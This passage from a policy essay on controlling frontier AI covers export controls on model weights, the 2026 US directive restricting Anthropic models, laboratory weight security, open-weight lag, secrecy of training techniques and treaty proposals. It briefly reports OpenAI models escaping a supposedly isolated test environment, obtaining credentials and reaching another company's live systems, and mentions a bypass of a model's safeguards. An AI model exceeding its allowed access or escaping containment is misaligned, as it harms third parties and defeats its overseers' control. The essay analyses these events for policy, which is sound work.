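The 18 partners included Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and much of Western Europe, but not the former CoCom members Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and Turkey. BIS also claimed authority over weights that a foreign company trained abroad, if the data centre used advanced chips subject to American controls. It specified that this included fine-tuned and compressed copies of those weights. Otherwise, a company could have altered a model slightly and argued that the result was a different item.

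BIS exempted all open-weight models. It had little choice, since export regulations generally do not cover published technology. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. This automatically applied the old principle of foreign availability, under which there is no point in licensing the export of something when anyone can download something better. The second exemption is sensible for keeping a lead but awkward for safety, because the release of one dangerous open model would free every weaker closed model from control, though by then controlling the closed models would prevent little.

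BIS based this second exemption on training operations instead of capabilities. A closed model escaped control if its training took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks. If matching the open model took 3 × 10^26 operations with ordinary methods, a laboratory with better private methods might train a stronger model with 2 × 10^26 and, on a literal reading, export it freely. An exporter who was unsure could ask BIS for a ruling. The fixed threshold had a similar weakness. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below it, so the entry would not have covered them.

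The security conditions were more demanding. A partner-country company that wanted weights without a licence had to store them in a facility that met the requirements of FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for cloud services that hold unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. The server area could not have windows, and the site needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. The operator also had to put proprietary training techniques in the same top security category as the weights.

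These conditions were perhaps the most useful part of the rule for safety, because they protected the weights from thieves of any nationality. But they applied only to exports, so a laboratory could avoid them by keeping every copy in the United States, where most of the weights worth stealing presumably were.

### A rule that nobody enforced

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. The department described the rescission as "announced" in the web version of the announcement and as "initiated" in the PDF version.

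The difference mattered because an agency cannot repeal a regulation just by announcing that it will. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for a ruling in November 2025. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued the following May, found that the rule remained legally in effect because Commerce had only planned to rescind it. It also found that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before acting on it. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters of weights to keep checking their transactions against the old requirements, since the government has five years to bring a case.

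BIS ended the uncertainty on 19 November 2026 by publishing an interim final rule that removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including ECCN 4E091, as Morrison Foerster reported. The rule took effect that day, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the American control list therefore has no entry for model weights.

BIS also confirmed that it had never enforced the 2025 rule, so ECCN 4E091 provides no evidence about whether licensing weights would work. Nobody knows how many licences companies would have sought, or whether the exemptions would have worked as intended. The United States had left its 1964 controls on technology exports to friendly countries in a similar limbo.

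### Restricting access instead of the file

Before BIS deleted the entry for weights, the government had tried another approach. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted.

Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable, the version for general use, had been on sale for three days. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could access the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The 2025 rule had exempted such employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users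 from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but if its description is right, the directive kept very little from attackers that they could not get elsewhere.

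On 26 June, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable worldwide. The company had clearance to release Mythos 5 to American organizations, but said it would coordinate with the government before widening access for foreign partners.

The directive's legal basis was uncertain. BIS had advised exporters in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the software or its source code, was not an export. Mayer Brown added that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

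OpenAI had no such letter, but on 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for approval of a broad release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to compulsory licensing. The think tank firmly opposes the administration, but OpenAI's own announcement supports its main point that a company delayed a release because officials asked. The administration reportedly completed its framework for such reviews in August, but had still not published it in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Two bills in Congress, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would begin to set out the government's powers over frontier models in public law.

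Like the deemed export rule, the directive was based on nationality, which fits badly with the danger officials described. It stopped American attackers as well as foreign ones only because Anthropic could not separate the two, and it also stopped people defending networks. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to the models without warning or contractual remedy.

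Still, the government recalled a product after its release, which Cold War officials could rarely do with either know-how or machines. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users. The recall was possible because customers had never had a copy of the model weights.

### Few holders, or anyone at all

The 1991 National Academies panel considered an item controllable if it had few suppliers, if few users could pass it on, and if officials could trace it. Closed frontier weights fit the first condition well. The Center for American Progress names three American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as clearly ahead, which is fewer suppliers than most items on CoCom's list had.

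Closed weights also meet the second condition. A hosted model can have hundreds of millions of users while only the developer and the few cloud companies that run it hold its weights. The panel did not foresee this, and assumed that a product with millions of users was a commodity that could not be controlled.

The weak point of controlling model weights is that copies are hard to trace. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft, as they would if a grinder disappeared from a factory floor. Customs officers cannot inspect for copied files either. The size of the file helps a little, since several terabytes leaving a network at an unusual hour should attract attention. But once one copy is out, its holder can make as many more as they like, and the control then depends on every holder being unwilling to share.

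Openly released weights fail all three conditions on the first day. Everyone who downloads them becomes a possible supplier, and no government can find all the copies. American licensing rules do not bind a Chinese laboratory that publishes its own model. CoCom dealt with foreign suppliers by recruiting them as members, but China is both the main supplier of strong open-weight models and the main target of American controls, so no similar arrangement is in prospect.

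### How well laboratories guard their weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, is the standard study of weight theft. It identified 38 ways to steal weights, from phishing and bribery to tampering with hardware before delivery. It also sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, from an amateur with around $1,000 and a few days to a leading state agency with about 1,000 specialists, years of preparation and up to $1 billion.

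For each class of attacker, the study described a level of security that would probably stop it. It recommended that laboratories keep all copies of their weights on a few closely monitored systems, cut the number of employees with access, and have outsiders test their defences by attacking them. The researchers judged that nobody could yet achieve the fifth level, and that a company would probably need the government's help to reach it.

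Some laboratories have since adopted measures of this kind. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter protections that included a limit on how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights. The limit makes stealing a large file take much longer, so the thief is more likely to be caught. The company designed these protections against criminals and other non-state groups, and did not claim they would stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

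Laboratories' security in 2026 is harder to judge because they have good reason to keep the details private. Since January, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but it lets them choose the level of protection. The one detailed federal standard that BIS had written for protecting weights disappeared with ECCN 4E091.

The July break-in at Hugging Face is discouraging. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that OpenAI believed it was testing its models in an isolated environment, yet the models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and reached another company's live systems. As far as is publicly known, nobody took weights from OpenAI. But a laboratory has to know which of its computers can reach the outside world in order to guard its weights, and the incident shows that a leading laboratory was wrong about this.

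Attackers have also become better equipped. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public model completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack on a company network as the best one 18 months earlier. Each attempt cost about £65. RAND defined its classes of attacker on the assumption that a capable attack takes many skilled people and a large budget. If a criminal group can rent some of that skill, defences built to stop the third class may now face attackers closer to the fourth. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws, so the net effect is uncertain. A reasonable guess is that the best-protected laboratories could stop most criminals but would probably lose model weights to a major state that made stealing them a priority.

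### How long a closed model stays ahead

If open-weight models soon match a closed model, its weights lose their advantage while they are still secret. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the gap at about three months on 3 December. He compared the general benchmark scores of the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with those of the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a longer gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

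A lead of a few months is very short compared with the Cold War, when the 1991 panel thought the West led the Soviet Union by eight years on average. The short lead roughly limits what secrecy can achieve against people who only use models, because a criminal who fails to steal this month's best model can download a comparable one a few months later. Guarding the file delays such people, and the safety value of that delay depends on what defenders do in the meantime. Half a year is enough to repair many flaws in a web browser if its makers get early access to the model that finds them, but it may do little for a hospital that cannot replace its old computers.

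Followers achieved a three-month lag while the leading laboratories kept their weights private. Had someone published the weights, the lag for each model would have been zero from that day, and followers would have had a better base for their next one. The three-month lag therefore does not mean that guarding weights is worth only three months.

The estimates also measure the lag from public release, but a thief could steal the weights before then. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but did not sell a model of that class to the public until June. Someone who stole the weights in April would have gained about two months on top of the measured lag. Those early months may be the most valuable to a state that wants to use the best models for its own research or intelligence work.

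A model's overall score can hide a large gap in the ability that matters. In July the British and American AI testing institutes tried Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in Chrome's software for running web pages' code. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it scored 32 percent overall, up from 24 percent for the previous best open-weight model. But it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious result an attacker can get, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. On a simulated company network with 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less out of them. A thief could remove the safeguards too, so the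 comparison is a fairly good guide to what a thief would gain.

Kimi K3's single success matters more for safety than how far it trails the leading models. Anyone can now download a model that sometimes breaks into a weakly defended network without human help, so securing the weights of closed models with similar ability no longer prevents anyone from getting that ability. Securing the weights of stronger models still keeps their greater abilities from people without access, until an open-weight model matches them.

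For states competing over a lead, short lags make a single theft less valuable, because free models will overtake the stolen one within months. Short lags also make it more attractive to stay inside a laboratory's network and copy each new model as it appears. All of these estimates assume that somebody keeps publishing weights. If Moonshot and its Chinese competitors kept their best weights private, the measured lag would grow, but those companies and the government they answer to would be as capable as before.

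## Training techniques as the target

Stolen weights give a thief one model, which free models may overtake within months, while a stolen training technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Leading laboratories therefore keep many of their methods secret, as well as their weights. A government that tried to stop those methods from spreading would be following Bucy's 1976 advice, though some of the most valuable know-how in AI can be stated in one sentence.

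### What an algorithmic insight looks like

The techniques that RAND calls algorithmic insights include some famous published ones:

- In 2017, researchers at Google described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Earlier designs mostly read a text one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once and calculates how much each should affect the reading of the others, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.
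- In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best way to spend a fixed amount of computation. A training run takes roughly C = 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D the number of word fragments it reads. They found that N and D should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 fragments per parameter, and that most developers were building models too large for the amount of text they used. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat one four times its size that had taken about as much computation.
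- Also in 2022, Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the questions they put to a model. Its accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems rose from 18 to 79 percent.

Finding the Chinchilla rule took hundreds of training runs, but anyone can pass it on in a sentence. Model weights are also expensive to produce and easy to copy, but a laboratory can at least limit how fast a terabyte file leaves its network, which would not protect a rule this short.

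A training recipe is spread across code, documents and people's memories, so a laboratory that secures its code can still lose the recipe through conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their workshop said that something as important as the transformer's central idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Other insights consist of tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody can memorise, so they are much harder to steal.

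### RAND's plan for protecting insights

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) listed the security of algorithmic secrets among the open questions of AI governance. RAND made the first systematic attempt at an answer in a July 2026 study. It reviewed the literature and asked 20 experts how feasible each kind of theft would be for each of the five classes of attacker defined in RAND's earlier work on model weights. Nearly all the experts came from security, and only one had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. Their ratings are therefore better evidence about how spies operate than about which techniques are worth stealing.

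The study lists 44 ways to steal an insight. Most also apply to weights, but six are new, and they matter mainly because people can see, hear and repeat an insight. Spies can watch or listen from inside or outside the building, read a screen over someone's shoulder, draw a researcher out in conversation, or approach former employees. They can also plant training data that later makes a model reveal what it has learned.

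The experts worried most about human sources. They also thought even amateurs could carry out some of the thefts, because these rely on the laboratory's own mistakes, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. A laboratory's AI tools are another weak point, because a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show an engineer a method from a project they have no permission to see.

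RAND's main remedy is compartmentalization, dividing the secrets so that few people know more than a part of them. The study sets out five cumulative levels of protection, each matched to a class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added protection | Burden on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection, private test models | Minimal |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | Need-to-know sharing, encrypted devices, exit procedures for leavers | Minimal |
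| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with codewords, monitoring of staff behavior, no personal devices | Noticeable |
| 4 | Most state operations | Networks cut off from the internet, two-person access, shielded rooms, travel rules | Changes how the organization works |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by leading states | Separate buildings, government-style vetting, no remote work, on-site living quarters | Severe |

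Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who works in a compartment called SUMMIT and needs a result from another called ALPINE. At level 4, two authorised people in ALPINE must approve the request, and Chen receives a summary with a hidden marker that would identify the source of a leak. At level 5, Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. Two researchers there prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it on a storage device to a handoff point.

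The study acknowledges that these measures have limits. A laboratory can keep weights off laptops, but researchers need to use insights in their daily work, and the study calls isolating insights completely "extremely difficult, possibly even infeasible". Planted employees remain hard to detect at level 4, where compartments only limit what each one can take. The study says only that someone "could plausibly" claim level 5 would stop a leading state's most important operations. No level protects a method that outsiders can infer from the product. The study's example is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Competitors could see the idea as soon as such models went on sale.

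Secrecy also slows the laboratory that practises it. AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas, which compartments are designed to prevent. Suppose that strict compartments cut a leading laboratory's progress in a year to nine months' worth. Its lead then shrinks unless secrecy slows its rivals by more than three months over the same year. The experts disagreed about whether the highest levels were worth the slowdown. They agreed much more about levels 1 and 2, which have few drawbacks and should probably be adopted by a laboratory regardless of its view on export controls.

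### What a technique is worth without the chips

The case for controlling training techniques is that a good one can be reused. If it cuts the computation needed for a given result by a factor of k, it does so for every later model it suits, and the reduction multiplies with those from other techniques. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival that had stolen this method before publication would not have gained a model, but could have made each of its later language models more useful.

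Keeping training techniques secret also makes chip controls more effective. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a follower with a fifth of the leader's computing power and methods a year behind has only a fifteenth of the leader's effective computing power. If the leader's methods leak, the follower's share rises to a fifth. No government can reverse such a leak, whereas chips that reach a rival eventually wear out.

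A technique is worth much less to someone who cannot use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that using a stolen technique requires computing power, data and capable engineers, though a thief who lacks these could sell it to someone who has them. They describe the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of techniques substituting for hardware, because its models matched leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computation. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of its V3 model at $5.6 million, but that figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts estimated the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million, so it still needed a great many chips despite its more efficient methods.

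Discovering a technique can take much less compute than exploiting it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers worked out about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, or around 10^21 operations. One eight-chip server could perform that many operations in about four days.

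However, Scher also cites work by Gundlach and colleagues showing that the benefits of several of the most important innovations differ between small and large training runs, which fits Davidson's point about scale. Engineers at leading companies report that many ideas that do well in small experiments disappoint in large ones. A small group can therefore invent plausible techniques but may be unable to tell which ones matter. If so, one of a leading laboratory's best secrets may be which published ideas work at scale. A list of those ideas would be short and easy to steal, but no outsider could compile it without running the large experiments.

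Some techniques need hardly any computing power, and these are more worrying for safety than for national advantage. RAND singles out methods applied after training, such as fine-tuning, prompting, and software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. A small group could use them to get more out of a model it downloaded for free. A method that cuts the cost of a billion-dollar training run would do little for that group directly, although it could greatly help a rival state.

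### Rediscovery, publication and the unwritable list

A secret technique loses its value once others find it independently. RAND calls the time before this happens, or before something better replaces the technique, its "shelf life", which it says might be weeks for some innovations and years for others. The study says laboratories should consider independent discovery but does not estimate how common it is. Nobody seems to have counted how often AI laboratories find the same technique separately, and counting is hard while they keep their methods secret.

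Two cases from cryptography show how long a technique can stay secret. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a way to encrypt messages with a key that anyone may know. GCHQ kept it secret, but three researchers at MIT found the same method and published it in 1977. IBM researchers knew by 1974 of differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by tracking how small changes to a message alter its encrypted form. They kept it secret at the request of the US National Security Agency, and academics published it around 1990. The secrets lasted about four and sixteen years, at a time when few researchers worked openly in the field. Far more people are looking for new techniques in AI, so secrets there probably don't last as long.

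Reasoning models are another example of how little time a laboratory may gain by hiding a method after it has shown the result. OpenAI showed its first one, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. In January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot, within days of each other, each published a way to train such models by rewarding correct final answers. These discoveries were not fully independent, since both companies had seen from o1 that the approach could work.

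The more laboratories are searching for a technique, the sooner one of them is likely to find it. Suppose that each of five rival laboratories has an independent 20 percent chance per year of finding a technique. The chance that none of them has found it is 0.8^5, or 33 percent, after one year and 11 percent after two. If they all keep their findings secret, any particular rival still has a 64 percent chance of lacking it after two years. If the first to find it publishes, everyone has it. How long an American control worked would therefore depend on the most open competent laboratory in the world, and Chinese companies have published many of their methods along with their weights.

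A regulator would also need to define the techniques it controlled. The Pentagon's know-how list failed partly because its entries were too vague to decide cases, and precise entries would have revealed secrets. Training techniques are even harder to list because the most valuable one is often still undiscovered. A list could cover it only with a broad entry such as "methods that improve training efficiency", which would also cover much of computer science.

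American law has one model for controlling discoveries in advance. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe how the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about the design and production of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private citizen. The whole subject was secret until officials released part of it, so they did not have to list each discovery. This "born secret" rule suits nuclear weapons because few people work on bomb design for any other purpose. It seems to suit AI training less well, because a better way to train a neural network might come from someone trying to detect tumours and would work just as well for a chatbot.

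### Fundamental research and the First Amendment

In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration worried that Soviet scientists were learning too much from American universities. The National Academy of Sciences set up a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to examine the problem. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), found that a good deal of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union but that open scientific communication accounted for very little of it. The Corson panel thought that the United States would do better to stay ahead through fast, open research than to hide its results. It would have left most university work unrestricted and classified the small part that needed secrecy. Between these it allowed a narrow grey area for lighter controls, where a technology had to meet four conditions at once:

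- It is developing rapidly, and little time passes between basic science and application.
- It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

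With China in place of the Soviet Union, AI training techniques clearly meet the first condition and arguably the next two. They mostly fail the last because China is itself a major source of these techniques. A method known only to one American laboratory might still qualify until someone else finds it.

President Reagan adopted the panel's general approach in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189, which stated that fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" and that classification should be used where security required control. The directive defined fundamental research as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and the exemption in today's export regulations rests on the same test. A laboratory can therefore still remove a dangerous method from export control by publishing it.

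Congress could try to close this gap by classifying AI research, but the First Amendment would probably limit how far it could go. Mark and Scher argue that a ban on publishing research would be a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens. American courts presume such orders unconstitutional. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused the government's request to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, and the test that emerged from the case is whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm.

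The government has met that test for a technical secret at least once, in 1979, when it persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on the born secret rule. The episode supports both sides, since a judge accepted that some technical knowledge is too dangerous to print, but the knowledge was published anyway.

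The case for blocking publication would be weaker for AI research. The judge in 1979 knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas in September 2025 Mark and Scher could point to no comparable demonstration of AI's destructive power. The break-in at Hugging Face has since shown that AI agents can cause real damage. Even so, it would be hard to persuade a court that publishing a particular training method would surely cause irreparable harm. Courts might protect a company's research less than a university's, but Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to cover both to some degree.

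The government would also need a new law, because no agency now has the authority to classify privately developed AI research. A new agency would then have to write rules under procedures too slow for AI. The researchers say White House reviews can take 90 days before and after a public comment period, and approval to collect information from laboratories can take another 208 days. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process. That would speed up rulemaking, but the same procedures give outsiders their main chance to tell an agency that it has misunderstood a technique.

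The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gives the government a narrower power to forbid an inventor to disclose or use the contents of a patent application. Officials have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography. But the law applies only to inventors who seek patents, and a laboratory that wants to keep a training method secret has little reason to file for one.

### Banning research by treaty

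The most ambitious proposal would stop the research itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty to halt progress towards AI that is much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing it. The drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects such an AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Their only aim is safety, and they accept that the United States would give up its lead in AI.

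The treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. It would also require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. The drafters do not usually favor restricting research, but they think these limits would fail unless research were restricted too. As training became more efficient, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually consumer computers. A sudden advance could have the same effect with little warning. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start.

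Under Article VIII, governments would restrict work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also restrict the design of better AI chips and the development of training methods meant to evade monitoring. An international office would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must prevent. The ban on assistance would cover funding, teaching and publishing, so that a project could not evade the restrictions by splitting its work between countries. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

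The office could revise its categories as the field changed, which partly solves the problem of listing unknown methods. The treaty's rule for training runs between the two thresholds is more promising. Developers could use only approved methods, perhaps from a published list. Inspectors would then need to recognise known methods instead of anticipating new ones, and the list would reveal no secrets. The exemption for applications is harder to defend, because a method invented for medical images may also improve general models.

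According to Barnett's figures, about half of past innovations needed fewer than eight H100s, which is half of what the treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility. They used a tenth of the computation that would require approval. Inspectors who watched only large clusters and large training runs would have missed those experiments, so stopping similar ones would depend on the research ban.

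In June 2026, Scher, who also worked on the treaty and the First Amendment analysis, examined how governments could check compliance. The study lists 28 mechanisms but does not say which research a treaty should ban. For secret projects, Scher trusts whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work most. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program for reporting financial crime, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests interviews with researchers, international search warrants and sting operations.

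Known laboratories would face closer supervision. An AI system could read their code and alert inspectors only when it found a forbidden method, so inspectors would not see the laboratories' other secrets. Laboratories might have to register their research plans in advance and submit results before publication. Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the declared research did not explain. Scher admits, though, that nobody can yet predict capabilities well enough to treat such a result as proof.

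One of the study's best ideas is to review the code of every training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might develop a technique on a few hidden chips, but it would probably want a large cluster to exploit it. Reviewers would catch the technique if that cluster were monitored, but not if it were in a secret data centre, which is the difficulty that worries Scher most.

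The rest of enforcement would rely largely on fear of punishment. Scher guesses that criminalizing frontier research would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. The estimate assumes that research depends on people, who can be interviewed, frightened or tempted to inform on their employers. Once AI systems can do most of the research, a violator would need only chips and a capable model.

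Many of these measures would be intrusive, and Scher warns that governments could use them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A treaty would not remove the American constitutional problem, because courts would still review the laws implementing it under the First Amendment.

### Methods that laboratories withhold by choice

The First Amendment restrains only the government, so researchers can choose not to publish. Scientists have withheld dangerous results before. In early 1940, physicists in the United States led by Leo Szilard began withholding papers that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. One of these papers reported that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Their project might have gone differently had they read the American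 result. Withholding it worked partly because the German scientists made a mistake, and researchers who keep a result secret cannot count on competitors doing the same.

Biologists went further in 1975 at the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. Scher and colleagues cite the conference as evidence that scientists may accept limits on their research even when no law requires them to.

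An AI laboratory that keeps a method private also holds back its competitors, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is acting for safety or profit. Scher lists such secrecy as one of the measures that could support a treaty, whatever the motive. If the leading laboratories neither publish nor leak their methods, a secret project can learn from others only what the open-source community knows, which may be several months behind the frontier. That would delay the project at first, but it would not assure other governments over time that the project had made no discoveries of its own.

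RAND's study leaves each laboratory to decide which insights to withhold. A single method can make models both safer and more capable, which complicates one sensible rule, that laboratories publish methods that make models safer and withhold those that make powerful models cheaper to train or more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made language models more useful and brought their behavior closer to what people wanted, so a laboratory that had kept it secret would have denied competitors a safety improvement along with a commercial one.

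## Tacit expertise as the target

Even if a laboratory publishes nothing, a researcher who resigns takes away the techniques they remember and skill that nobody wrote down. China's limits on foreign travel by AI specialists cover both. Such limits are worth imposing only if much of the ability to train a frontier model exists in people alone and is slow to pass on.

### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

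The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for the CIA's in-house journal, Dennis traces the idea to Polanyi's fear that governments would take over science, as they had in Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union. If part of science existed only in the people who practised it, no ministry could possess that part. Polanyi was defending scientific freedom, but his argument also suggests that officials would find it hard to control expertise through licences.

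The best-known test of the idea began in 1970. Harry Collins, a master's student in sociology, was looking for a thesis topic in the University of Essex's laboratories, according to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), and ended up writing about a group that was trying to copy a new kind of laser. The TEA laser ran on gas at ordinary air pressure, where an electric discharge tends to collapse into a spark. A Canadian defence laboratory had one working in 1968 and kept it secret for two years. After that, any laser laboratory could afford to try building one. Collins (1974) explained in *The TEA Set* that the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and that someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

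Collins found no laboratory that had built a working TEA laser from published papers alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who had one running, and advice from a go-between who had never built one was not enough. Even direct contact did not guarantee success. The study covered only a few laboratories and one device, but whether the laser worked was an unusually clear test of whether a laboratory had acquired the know-how.

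The barrier did not last long, because manufacturers turned the tacit expertise into an artifact. By 1974 two or three firms were selling TEA lasers, so a laboratory that could not learn to build one could buy one. Dennis describes the same thing happening to the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. In the 1930s a laboratory that wanted one generally had to hire a student of its inventor, but today a factory can order an accelerator from a supplier. Similarly, copying DNA with the polymerase chain reaction once took a technician with "golden hands", and now takes a machine and some training.

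Know-how, as Bucy used the term, is only partly tacit. He held that it "can be taught and learned", and much of what the task force wanted to guard was in manuals and engineering documents, which makes it technique rather than tacit expertise. The tacit part was what foreign engineers learned by working beside American ones.

### Nuclear weapons

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked in a 1995 study, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), whether the world could forget how to make nuclear weapons. If the important knowledge about bombs is tacit, it could die out with the people who have it.

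Physics seems to have been the smaller part of building the atomic bomb at Los Alamos. The laboratory's first plan, in 1942, called for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000. The idea of the bomb was essentially complete by April 1943, when Robert Serber lectured on it to the first recruits. The staff then had to learn how to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, set them off at the same instant, and shape plutonium, a metal that had not existed in usable quantities before.

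MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, yet they called a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25 percent of the actual explosion. They used judgement to decide which parts of a program to trust. A newcomer with the right physics background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee estimated that the country had about fifty good designers. Another had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design and failed, because the subject was "too dynamic".

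These people had a reason to exaggerate, because many opposed a ban on nuclear testing and the claim that only tests could train a designer helped their case. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but point out that the minority who favored a ban did not deny the role of judgement.

The history of the bomb's spread does not depend on anyone's testimony.

| Country | Work began | First atomic test | Years taken | Contact with earlier designers | Further years to a hydrogen bomb |
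|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None existed | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No, but had stolen plans | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | 8 |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | 3 |

The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb, but the Soviet team trying to copy it still had to repeat the American calculations and experiments. When the team's leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, an official questioned why he needed so many, and the project eventually needed several times that number.

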